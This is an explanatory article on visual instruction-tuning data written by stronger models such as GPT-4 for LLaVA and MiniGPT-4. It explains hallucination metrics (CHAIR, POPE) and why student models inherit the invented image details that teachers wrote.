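# Visual instruction-tuning data written by stronger models, and the errors students inherit from it

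## What is visual instruction tuning, and why do models write its data?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. It can answer questions about a photograph, such as what is in it, how many people there are or what is unusual about the scene. Visual instruction tuning teaches the model to do this by fine-tuning it on images paired with instructions and the answers it should give. For many of these models, a stronger AI model wrote those answers, and some of what it wrote about the images was false.

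### How the model works and learns

A vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, usually one for each small square patch. The connector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's text as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, still describes this as the usual design.

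*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, April 2023) presented LLaVA, a simple example. Its vision encoder is CLIP, which other researchers had already trained on pairs of images and texts. Its language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. The connector is a single matrix $W$, which turns the encoder's image features $Z$ into $H = WZ$. The language model receives $H$ as a sequence of vectors, each the same size as its word vectors.

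Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$, on about 595,000 captioned images, to align the image vectors with the word vectors. Then they trained $W$ and the language model together on the instruction data. The encoder, which reads the pixels, stayed frozen throughout, so the instruction data changed only $W$ and the language model.

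The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, meaning that the model learns to reproduce given answers. Write $v$ for the image, $q$ for the instruction and any earlier turns of the conversation, and $x_1, \dots, x_L$ for the tokens of the answer in the training data. The model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns that answer the probability

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid v, q, x_{<i}),$$

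where $x_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before the $i$-th. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this probability as high as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, to make the loss $-\sum_i \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid v, q, x_{<i})$ as low as possible. Only answer tokens count towards the loss. The model gets no credit for predicting the user's questions.

The formula does not compare the answer with the image, which matters only as far as it helps the model predict the text. Suppose a training answer mentions a car that is not in the photograph. If the model gives the word "car" a probability of 0.02, the word adds about 3.9 to the loss; if it gives 0.5, the word adds only about 0.7. Training therefore raises the probability of "car", just as it would if the photograph showed one.

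### Why a stronger model wrote the answers

Each training example for visual instruction tuning needs an instruction, an image and an answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes this format. In early 2023 researchers had plenty of captioned images, because anyone can collect them from the web, but few conversations about images. Hiring people to write these conversations was slow. Liu and colleagues add that the job was hard to specify for crowd workers, who were familiar with writing captions but not with a task like "ask something interesting about this picture and answer it well".

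An easy way to make instruction data was to put a request such as "describe this image briefly" in front of an existing caption. Liu and colleagues did this for their first training stage, but they judged the result too uniform and too shallow to teach a model to converse, since every answer was still a caption.

Developers of text-only chatbots had just solved the same problem by training on text from a better model. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stanford's Alpaca learned from 52,000 samples written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Vicuna from about 150,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Calls to a commercial model cost less than human annotators and came back faster. Doing the same with images was the obvious next step, but according to Li, Gan and colleagues, no strong model that could interpret images was open to the public, even though OpenAI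 had demonstrated this ability in GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers could use the text-only GPT-4, so Liu and colleagues gave it captions and object coordinates in place of the image and had it write as if it could see the image.

The *teacher* is the stronger model that writes the training text, and the *student* is the model that learns from it. A *text-only teacher* gets a written *symbolic description* of the image, which consists of captions and boxes that give each object's name and position. A *vision-capable teacher* gets the image itself.

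Li, Gan and colleagues report a dispute over how much text-only students can gain from imitating a stronger model. Sceptics found that these students picked up ChatGPT's style well but its factual accuracy poorly. Li, Gan and colleagues argue that following instructions and storing knowledge are separate abilities, and that imitation is good for teaching the first. Students that describe images face a further problem, because the teacher's text can be wrong about the image paired with it in the training data.

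### Hallucination and how to measure it

A *hallucination* is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Suppose a photograph shows a man standing on a lawn beside a red bicycle, with a dog sitting next to him. A student that mentions a parked car has hallucinated an object. If it calls the bicycle blue, it has hallucinated an attribute, and if it says the man is riding the bicycle, it has hallucinated a relation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that are definitely absent from objects whose presence nobody could verify from the picture, and counts both as hallucinations. House keys in the man's pocket would be an unverifiable object.

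Most of the evidence on inherited errors rests on two measures, CHAIR and POPE. Both concern objects only.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced **CHAIR** (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) because the usual metrics, which compare a caption with human-written ones, can reward captions that mention objects not in the image. In the paper's example, a woman is talking on a phone, and one model's caption adds that she is sitting on a bench. The image has no bench, but the caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common metric of this type, while another model's correct caption scored 0.54.

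CHAIR works on photographs from COCO, a public collection in which annotators marked every instance of 80 kinds of object and wrote several captions per image. A program picks out the words in the student's description that name one of the 80 kinds, using a list of synonyms (so that "player" counts as a person), and checks each against the annotators' labels and captions. It then computes two fractions, for both of which lower is better:

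$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with an invented object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

Suppose the student describes the man on the lawn this way: "A man rides a blue bicycle down a street. A dog sits next to him, and a car waits behind them." The description names four objects from the list (person, bicycle, dog, car), and the car is invented, so the per-object score is 1/4, or 25%. One of the two sentences contains an invented object, so the per-sentence score is 50%. The description contains four errors, but CHAIR counts only the car. It leaves out "blue" because that is an attribute, "rides" because that is a relation, and "street" because streets are not among the 80 kinds.

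The per-sentence score also needs care because captions have become longer. In 2018 a caption was one sentence, but students now write whole paragraphs. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which allows descriptions of up to 512 tokens, divides the number of captions with an invented object by the total number of captions, so the example above scores 100%. A longer description is also more likely to contain an error, even if the student is equally reliable per object. If each object mention has an independent 5% chance of being invented, a description that names four objects has a 19% chance of containing an error, and one that names twelve has a 46% chance.

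The wording of the request can also change the scores substantially. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of COCO images. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and the per-object score rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, while the average caption grew by about 40%. The change in wording also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on the per-object score. CHAIR figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the request and the length limit were the same.

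CHAIR does not penalize omissions. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) notes that a student can improve its score by saying little. A fix that makes descriptions shorter or vaguer will therefore look like a gain in accuracy unless someone also counts the real objects that the student no longer mentions.

Li, Du and colleagues designed **POPE** (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to address these problems. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" instead of requesting a free description. The standard version uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE chooses the absent objects in one of three ways. The random version draws them by chance, the popular version takes the objects most frequent in the whole collection,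 and the adversarial version takes those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture, which makes a wrong "yes" more likely.

For the man on the lawn, the questions might concern a person, a bicycle and a dog, and then a car, a chair and an umbrella. Say the student answers "yes" to the first four and "no" to the last two. Five of six answers are right, an accuracy of 83%. Of its four "yes" answers three are correct (precision 75%), and it has found all three objects that are present (recall 100%). POPE's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

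$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 1}{0.75 + 1} \approx 0.86.$$

F1 overstates the ability of a student that always answers "yes". Answering "yes" to all six questions gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, hence an F1 of 67%, although the student has shown no ability to tell present objects from absent ones. In 2023, LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and had an F1 of 67% with an accuracy of 51%. It helps to check accuracy and the share of "yes" answers before interpreting F1.

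POPE scores vary less with prompt wording than CHAIR scores do. When Li, Du and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question, its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, whereas four wordings of the caption request moved its per-object CHAIR score between 10.5% and 18.8%. The short answers also seem to reflect what a model would write unprompted. Of 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 said were absent, only 5 appeared in its captions. But POPE doesn't test number, colour or position, and a student that answers correctly when asked about a car may still write a long description containing something invented that no question covers. Other benchmarks test some of what POPE omits, including AMBER, which *MaskCD* (2025) describes as covering attributes and relations as well as the existence of objects.

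POPE also inherits mistakes from COCO's annotators. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck the labels. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli) and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1.

By then many models were getting more than 90% of both kinds of question right, so label errors made up a large share of the remaining "mistakes". In one test in *SpecLook* (2026), for example, 234 answers were wrong according to the original labels. With corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and only 56 were real errors. A difference of a point or two on POPE between recent models is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. But the gaps of 2023, when some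 students scored at chance and others near 90%, are too big for label errors to explain.

### Three generations of training data

Text-only teachers were a stopgap until developers gained access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Developers then began having it write the training text directly from the images, as in the ShareGPT4V captions of late 2023. About a year later, teachers were also writing *reasoning traces*, the written steps that lead from a question to an answer. Each change altered what information the teacher had about the image, and therefore how false statements could enter the data.

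| Period | What the teacher gets | What the teacher writes | How false statements can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Captions and labelled boxes, without the image | Conversations, detailed descriptions, answers with reasons | The teacher guesses at what the captions and boxes leave out |
| From late 2023 | The image | Long captions and answers | The teacher misreads the image |
| From late 2024 | A question about an image, with the image or a description of it | Reasoning traces | A step reports something that is not in the image, even if the final answer is right |

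## How did a text-only GPT-4 write conversations about images it could not see?

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 captions and bounding boxes from COCO, then paired the text it wrote with the original photographs. The resulting dataset, LLaVA-Instruct-158K, has about 158,000 examples. Other developers later reused the data and the method.

The result was LLaVA-Instruct-158K, a set of about 158,000 examples. Other developers later reused both the data and the method.

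### What GPT-4 received

COCO has five captions for each image, usually one short sentence each. A box consists of a label and four numbers, which give its left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the image's width and height. For instance, "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]" means a person extends from 68% to 77% of the way across the image and from 24% to 69% of the way down.

Each request to GPT-4 contained a system message with general instructions, a few worked examples, and the annotations for the new image. The system message for conversations includes the words "you are seeing a single image" and presents five sentences as a description of what GPT-4 sees. It calls for a conversation with someone who is curious about the photo, covering the types of objects, their number, actions, locations and relative positions. GPT-4 should "only include questions that have definite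 answers", meaning that one can either see the answer in the image or tell with confidence that the thing asked about is not there.

That rule would work well for a writer who could see the picture, but GPT-4 had to guess what a viewer could see. The conversation prompt in the paper's appendix supplies only captions, yet it calls for counts and relative positions, which captions seldom give. Captions are also poor evidence that something is absent. In the example below, none of the five captions mentions a bicycle, but the boxes include one, so a teacher with only the captions could not safely have answered "no" to a question about bicycles.

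This may be one reason the data had so few questions with the answer "no". A follow-up paper, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), attributes LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" to a lack of yes-or-no questions in the training data.

The system message also requires complex questions, for example about background knowledge or events in the scene. GPT-4 should answer these at length, with examples or reasoning steps that "make the content more convincing and well-organized", in several paragraphs if necessary. The same passage rules out questions about uncertain details, so GPT-4 had to write with certainty and at length from five sentences.

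### The worked examples

Liu and colleagues wrote the worked examples by hand, the only new human work in the data. In one example, the captions mention a red fire hydrant "deep in the snow", a recently plowed sidewalk, a hard winter and a movie theater. The first answer gives the hydrant's colour, which is in a caption. The second says that snow covers a significant portion of the hydrant but leaves part of it visible. This is a sensible guess from "deep in the snow", but the answer presents it as an observation. The last answer infers a harsh winter from the snow and discusses emergency access, late buses and damaged power lines over four paragraphs.

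The other printed example is more careful. The question is whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill skiing, and the answer states that the photo does not settle this but that cross-country is more likely, because the captions mention a trail sign and foothills. The answer still opens with "Based on what I can see in the photo", although its only evidence is the captions. GPT-4 was thus given one example of how to express doubt and several of how to present a caption as a first-hand observation.

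Captions can also be wrong. One of the five hydrant captions reads "A hotel for dogs in the snow in winter." *Hotel for Dogs* is a 2009 film, so the annotator probably misunderstood a title on the theater's sign. The worked example doesn't use this caption, but a text-only teacher can't catch such mistakes by checking captions against the image.

Detailed descriptions and complex reasoning had their own system messages. A copy of the LLaVA code on Hugging Face contains three worked examples for each. The answers in the detailed description examples are about 90 to 160 words long.

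### What GPT-4 wrote

GPT-4 wrote three kinds of text:

- 58,000 conversations, each with several questions and answers about one image.
- 23,000 detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 draft a list of requests, edited it down to 16, and picked one at random for each image. "Describe the following image in detail" is on the list, and so is "Write an exhaustive depiction of the given image".
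- 77,000 complex-reasoning items, each with one question that goes beyond what is visible and an answer that argues step by step.

The data covers about 80,000 images, each appearing about twice on average. In early trials, Liu and colleagues also used ChatGPT as the teacher, but GPT-4's text was consistently better, for example in spatial reasoning. Even so, most of the problems in the example they chose for their paper come from spatial statements.

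### The black SUV

The photograph shows people loading a car in an underground car park. One caption calls the vehicle black, two call it an SUV or sport utility vehicle, and one calls it a van. The captions also mention luggage around the vehicle, an underground parking area, a public garage and a trip. Twelve bounding boxes mark three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, the largest of which is the SUV.

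The table compares GPT-4's main statements with these annotations. A statement is marked "given" if a caption contains it, "inferable" if it follows with fair confidence from captions, boxes or common knowledge, and "no support" if nothing in the annotations justifies it.

| GPT-4's statement | What the annotations contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a black SUV | "Black" in one caption, "SUV" in another | Given |
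| It is in an underground parking area, likely a public garage | Two captions | Given |
| People are packing luggage for a trip | Two captions | Given |
| There are three people | Three boxes | Inferable |
| One stands closer to the vehicle's left side, one in the middle, one on the right | Their centres are 39%, 75% and 89% of the way along the SUV's box | No support |
| All three are working together to pack | The captions say only "people" | No support |
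| There are two backpacks and two suitcases | Four boxes, two of them almost identical | Inferable, but probably wrong |
| One backpack is near the left rear wheel | A box below the SUV's; no box for any wheel | No support |
| One suitcase is near the centre of the parking area | A small box near the left edge of the picture | No support |
| A bicycle is on the left side of the vehicle | A box at the left end of the SUV's box | Inferable |
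| Three other cars are behind the SUV | Three small boxes | Inferable |
| One of these cars is slightly to the left | All three are at the SUV's right edge or beyond it | No support |
| The luggage must not block the driver's view | Common knowledge about packing a car | Inferable |

The number of bags is probably wrong because of a fault in the annotations. One backpack has the box [0.755, 0.413, 0.846, 0.692], and one suitcase has [0.758, 0.413, 0.845, 0.69]. The suitcase's box lies inside the backpack's and covers 95% of its area. Two separate bags are unlikely to have such similar boxes, so annotators most likely labelled one bag twice. GPT-4 could not check the photograph, so it counted both labels and described four bags where there were probably three.

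The statement about the cars is a different kind of mistake, because the boxes gave GPT-4 enough information to avoid it. The three smaller cars begin 78%, 79% and 86% of the way across the picture, and the SUV ends at 79%, yet GPT-4 placed one of the cars to the left of the SUV. It did something similar with the people. It put them in the correct order from left to right, but the person it placed on the left is in the middle third of the vehicle, and the other two are near the right end.

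A statement that the annotations don't support may still be true of the photograph. GPT-4 could have correctly guessed, for example, that the backpack is next to a wheel. But the student model can't distinguish correct guesses from facts that came from the annotations, because GPT-4 wrote both in the same confident prose.

The three kinds of text also differ in how far they depart from the annotations. The printed conversation has three questions, about the type of vehicle, where it is and what the people are doing, and the captions answer all three. The reasoning answer starts with facts from the captions and then moves to general advice on loading a car, hedged with phrases such as "might have to". All the statements marked "no support" come from the detailed description. One example cannot show how common such errors are in the whole dataset, but it shows that they can enter through the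 detailed descriptions.

### What captions and boxes leave out

GPT-4 had information about colour only when a caption mentioned it. In the SUV example, the captions described the vehicle as black but did not give the colour of the bags, the clothes or the other cars. Captions also seldom quote the writing in a picture. For example, one of the hydrant captions mentions that a theater displays its show times but does not give the times.

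Boxes don't record which way anyone is facing. GPT-4 could not tell from the SUV image's annotations whether a person was looking at the luggage, a companion or the camera. Captions only occasionally supply this information, as when one says that the skier "looks at mountains". COCO's boxes also cover just 80 kinds of object, which don't include the pillars, ceiling lights and painted lines that a car park would normally have. They don't include wheels either, and the boxes don't show which end of the SUV faces the camera, so GPT-4 had to assume the position of the "left rear wheel".

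Depth is harder to recover than it may seem. Boxes do contain a clue to distance, because far-away things look small. In a simple model of a camera, an object of real height $H$ at distance $Z$ has the height

$$h = f\,\frac{H}{Z}$$

in the picture, where $f$ is fixed for a given photograph. The tallest of the three person boxes takes up 45.2% of the picture's height and the shortest 10.7%. If both people are equally tall and fully visible, the second is about 4.2 times as far from the camera as the first.

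GPT-4 wrote that the person with the shortest bounding box was helping to pack. That box lies entirely inside the SUV's box, and its four coordinates fit several scenes. The SUV could be hiding most of the person, the person could be sitting in it, or the person could be a stranger in the distance, seen through its windows.

### How a request for detail produces guesses

The five SUV captions contain 59 words and repeat each other, with all five mentioning the vehicle and four mentioning luggage. GPT-4's detailed description has about 170 words. Its first sentence gives the vehicle's type and colour and the place, and a later sentence adds the packing and the trip, which leaves little else in the captions to use. To write another hundred words or so, GPT-4 had to get more detail from the bounding boxes.

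GPT-4 could have listed the labels and coordinates accurately, but the result would not have sounded like someone describing a photograph. Ordinary prose relates things to each other, putting a backpack "near" a wheel or a car "behind" another, or describing people as "working together". Many such relations cannot be determined from the boxes. A sentence that introduces three people also reads better if it gives each of them a place, and "left, middle and right" is the natural way to do so, whether or not the people are evenly spaced.

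When writing a conversation, GPT-4 could avoid gaps in the captions by choosing questions they answered, but it could not do this when asked for an exhaustive description. None of the 16 requests for such descriptions suggests leaving out what is unclear, and several call for more, with words such as "thorough", "comprehensive" and "great detail".

Some later developers added explicit warnings to their prompts. *GroundingGPT* (2024), which trained a model to give the positions of the objects it talks about, used a similar prompt with captions and boxes. The prompt limits questions and answers to 50 words and includes instructions not to introduce objects that the original descriptions lack, or to describe one object in a box as several, which is close to what happened with the bag beside the SUV. These rules address invented objects and double counting, but they can't supply the missing information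 about colour, gaze or depth, so a teacher that follows them has to include less detail.

### MiniGPT-4's descriptions

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came out in the same month as LLaVA and used a different approach, in which the model drafted its own training text. Zhu and colleagues connected a frozen vision encoder to a frozen Vicuna and trained only the layer between them, on about 5 million captioned images. The model could then generate text about images, but its output was repetitive, contained unfinished sentences and strayed off the subject. Zhu and colleagues wanted to correct this with a small set of good, detailed descriptions, but no such set existed.

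The MiniGPT-4 paper took 5,000 images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web pictures, and had its half-trained model describe each one. The prompt included "Give as many details as possible. Say everything you see." If an answer had 80 tokens or fewer, the model was told to continue, and the two parts were joined. ChatGPT then edited the drafts, with instructions to remove repeated sentences and meaningless characters, rewrite incomplete sentences and leave correct paragraphs alone.

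ChatGPT received only the paragraph, without the image or a caption. It could repair a broken sentence, but only the human check could catch a well-formed one that described something absent from the picture. Zhu and colleagues report that they verified the correctness of each description by hand, though the steps they list all concern wording, such as filtering out apologies ("I'm sorry I made a mistake...") and cutting redundant phrases. They kept about 3,500 of the 5,000 descriptions.

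Fine-tuning on the 3,500 descriptions took around seven minutes on one graphics processor and made the model's language much better. On 100 COCO images, Zhu and colleagues counted 35% of the model's detailed descriptions as failures before fine-tuning and 2% after. The model still made errors about the pictures, such as describing white tablecloths that were not there. When asked for as much detail as possible, it wrote 175 words on average, with a per-object CHAIR score of 9.6%. When asked for fewer than 20 words, it wrote about 29, with a score of 7.2%. Both scores come from the finished model, so we can't tell from them whether the 3,500 descriptions made hallucination better or worse.

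Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing their own set with human descriptions from Localized Narratives, in which annotators describe an image aloud while pointing at the parts they mean. The resulting model also wrote long descriptions, but in monotonous language, and it was worse at tasks such as explaining why a meme is funny. The evidence for this is a handful of printed examples, but it helps explain why developers accepted text from models despite the risk of errors. In early 2023, they lacked fluent, varied writing about images more than anything else.

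### Where the LLaVA data went next

LLaVA's dataset was free to download and about 45 times as large as MiniGPT-4's small one, and other projects soon added it to their own training data. *Mixture of Cluster-conditional LoRA Experts for Vision-language Instruction Tuning* (2023) lists all three parts of LLaVA's data (conversations, descriptions and reasoning items) among InstructBLIP's training sets. Other developers copied the method. By October 2023, according to Liu and colleagues, they had used LLaVA's pipeline to write data about text in images and about single regions of an image, and one dataset had reached the scale of millions.

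The most influential reuse was in LLaVA-1.5, the successor Liu and colleagues presented that month. The original 158,000 examples make up 24% of its 665,000 instruction examples. Another 40,000 are text-only conversations with ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest come from older academic datasets and train the model to give short outputs: a word or phrase, the letter of a multiple-choice option, a one-sentence caption, or the coordinates of a region.

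GPT-4's 24% was the only part of the mixture with long, free-form answers about images. Liu and colleagues also attached a formatting instruction, such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase," to most of the short-answer data but not to the LLaVA examples. When a user asks LLaVA-1.5 to describe a picture without such an instruction, the request most closely resembles the ones that GPT-4 answered from captions and boxes. GPT-4's long answers also have more influence on training, because the loss counts every answer token and a 170-word description has far more tokens than a one-word answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that the detailed descriptions may contain some hallucinated content.

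Developers kept using this text after they had access to teachers that could see the image. *To See is to Believe* (2023) introduced a dataset written by GPT-4V and trained students on it with LLaVA-1.5's recipe, but added the older LLaVA data in its experiments with larger training sets. *MM1* (2024), on a family of Apple models, lists LLaVA's conversations and reasoning items in its final mixture, along with the ShareGPT4V captions. It does not list LLaVA's detailed descriptions, the part most likely to make GPT-4 guess.

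The 665,000-example mixture was still a standard training set for research in 2025. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5 and the smaller TinyLLaVA on it, and notes that the data for the next LLaVA model, LLaVA-NeXT, extends the same mixture. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) used it for both LLaVA-1.5 and QwenVL, after rewriting the 158,000 GPT-4 examples to match the style of each student's language model. Without a check against the image, such rewriting changes the wording but not the claims about the picture.

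The original data can be only a small part of newer, larger collections. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) assembled 22 million instruction examples from many sources. Even if all 158,000 original examples were among them, they would make up 0.7% of the total.

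## Why would invented details in training data become a habit of the student?

Training raises the probability of the words the teacher wrote, whether or not the image supports them. This explains why a student might repeat a false statement about a training image, but not why it would make similar statements about images it wasn't trained on. To explain that, we need to work out which student fits the training data best.

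### What the best-fitting student learns

Write $s$ for the symbolic description and $T(y \mid s)$ for the probability that the teacher writes the text $y$ when it gets $s$. The same image could have come with different descriptions, because other annotators would have written other captions. If $P(s \mid v)$ is the probability of description $s$ for image $v$, then the teacher writes $y$ for that image with the average probability

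$$\bar T(y \mid v) = \sum_s P(s \mid v)\, T(y \mid s).$$

The student's expected loss on image $v$ is

$$-\sum_y \bar T(y \mid v) \ln p_\theta(y \mid v) = H(\bar T) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar T \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of the teacher's text, is the same for every student. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's average, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when $p_\theta(y \mid v) = \bar T(y \mid v)$. The student learns how often the teacher asserts a detail for images like this one. Whether the detail is actually in the image affects what the student learns only if it affected what the teacher wrote. The argument applies to any kind of text, including captions and reasoning traces.

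Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), for agents that imitate a teacher who has information they lack. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among four doors. Three open freely, and one of these hides a reward of 2 while the other two hide a penalty of 2. The fourth is a safe door that needs a code but always gives a reward of 1. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and always opens that door. A student without this knowledge learns to pick one of the three free doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It never learns to use the safe door because the teacher never needs it. For a model that describes images, the equivalent of the safe door is to leave a detail out or say that it is unclear. GPT-4's instructions for writing the LLaVA data gave it little reason to do either.

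### A traffic light in 30% of street scenes

If 90 of 1,000 street photographs show a traffic light, and the teacher mentions one in 300 of its descriptions without regard to the image, about 27 of those mentions will be true by chance and 273 will be false. These numbers are made up, but the error is realistic. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of errors in visual instruction data, gives "a few traffic lights" as an example of an invented detail in the LLaVA data.

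Suppose a student that can see perfectly is trained on this data. The teacher mentioned a light in 30% of the scenes that have one and in 30% of those that don't, so the student that fits the data best gives a light a probability of 0.3 in every street scene. If it samples its words from its probabilities, it will mention a light in about 300 of 1,000 new street scenes, and about 273 of those mentions will be false.

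A student that described images accurately would have a higher loss on this data. Suppose it mentions a light with probability 0.99 when there is one and 0.01 when there isn't. Its average loss on this detail is 1.55 per image, compared with 0.61 for the student that mentions a light with probability 0.3 whatever the image shows. Further training on this data would therefore make the accurate student's descriptions less accurate.

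Researchers who study imitation usually worry that the student can't reproduce what the teacher does. According to *RAIL* (2026), this problem disappears if, once we know what the student observes, the teacher's own observations don't help us predict what the teacher will do. The traffic-light example meets this condition because the teacher chooses at random, so the student imitates the teacher perfectly, including its guesses.

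Real teachers are usually more accurate than this. COCO's bounding boxes label traffic lights, so a text-only teacher would usually have some evidence of whether a scene has one. Suppose the teacher mentions a light in 81 of the 90 scenes that have one and in 219 of the 910 that don't. It still mentions a light in 300 scenes, but a student with perfect sight now mentions one in 90% of the scenes that have one and in 24% of those that don't. If the teacher invents lights mainly where a caption mentions a junction, the student will invent them mainly at junctions.

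The student's vision encoder may also cause errors. Suppose every light is so small that the encoder produces the same vectors with or without it. The student then can't distinguish scenes that have a light from scenes that don't, so the best it can do is learn the average over both. Even a perfect teacher, which mentions the 90 real lights and no others, then produces a student that makes false statements.

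| Lights the teacher mentions | Can the student see the light? | Student mentions a light when there is one | Student mentions a light when there is none | False statements in 1,000 new street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, regardless of the image | Yes | 30% | 30% | 273 |
| 81 real, 219 invented | Yes | 90% | 24% | 219 |
| 81 real, 219 invented | No | 30% | 30% | 273 |
| 90 real, none invented | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0 |
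| 90 real, none invented | No | 9% | 9% | 82 |

Weihs and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated grid, where an agent with a limited field of view had to find a goal. The agent learned a better strategy from teachers whose view was closest to its own.

A wrong guess can also lead to more errors in the same description. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the recordings a prize follows every choice. A model trained on these recordings can't tell where the prize is and picks a box at random, but it then predicts a prize with certainty because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the box contains. Similarly, if the teacher mentions only real traffic lights, any mention in the training text is good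 evidence that a light is there. A student that has just guessed "traffic light" will continue as the teacher would have, perhaps by describing cars waiting for it to change. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the model can already observe the hidden information, which here is whether there is a light.

### Three lessons from one false statement

The derivation describes a student with unlimited data. A real student has a limited number of examples and could generalize from them in different ways. From a description that wrongly puts a traffic light in a street, it could learn a false fact about that one image, a false association between streets and traffic lights, or a general licence to assert things it hasn't seen. The three have different consequences for new images:

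| What the student learns | A new street scene without a light | A new photograph of a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact about one image | No effect | No effect |
| A false association | It often mentions a traffic light | No effect |
| A general licence | It adds some plausible detail, perhaps a light or a parked car | It adds some plausible detail, perhaps a kettle |

A false fact would do the least damage, since users rarely ask about training images. It is also the hardest of the three to learn, because nothing else in the data helps the student predict it. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on the instruction data for only three passes, so it had little chance to memorize individual errors. An association is easier to learn because thousands of descriptions can repeat it.

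Yu and colleagues found that invented details in the data often involve objects that frequently appear together. In their example, a model trained on such data may infer a car from a road even when the road is empty. POPE's adversarial questions test for this kind of error.

A single output seldom shows whether the student has learned to associate certain objects with a scene or has learned more generally to add details it can't see. Liu and colleagues print LLaVA's description of a man ironing clothes on a vehicle in a city street, which mentions other cars, a traffic light and a fire hydrant. The model could have got any of these from the image or from the word "street". A better test would be to remove only the false traffic lights from the training data and retrain the student. If it had learned an association, it would stop inventing traffic lights but still invent other objects, such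 as kettles, whereas if it had learned the general habit, it might invent somewhat fewer of both.

### What text models do with facts they don't know

Studies of text-only models offer some evidence on whether training on unsupported claims teaches a model to make them more generally. Researchers can test which facts a model knows and then train it on facts it doesn't. An unknown fact resembles a detail that a visual student can't make out, because in both cases the training answer makes a claim for which the model has no basis.

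In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", with true answers. The training sets were equal in size but had different shares of unknown facts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts before fine-tuning.

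The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. After 50 passes over a set with only unknown facts, the model answered just 56% of the test questions whose answers it had known best before training. It had answered 96% of them earlier in the same training run, at the point where its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked.

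Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven types of question that were not in the training set. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 on these questions, so the harm was smaller but still present. Learning unfamiliar answers to questions like "Where is X located?" made the model worse at questions like "Who founded Y?". Learning a false association between particular things would not obviously have this effect, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge.

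Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that training on unfamiliar questions teaches a model a "blind guess", which it then gives to other unfamiliar questions. In ordinary fine-tuning, this guess is the average of the training answers to the unfamiliar questions, as in the derivation above for a student whose input contains no useful information. When they changed the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the fine-tuned Llama 2 model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When the training set had just as many "I don't know" answers but they were unrelated to familiarity, the model gave that reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

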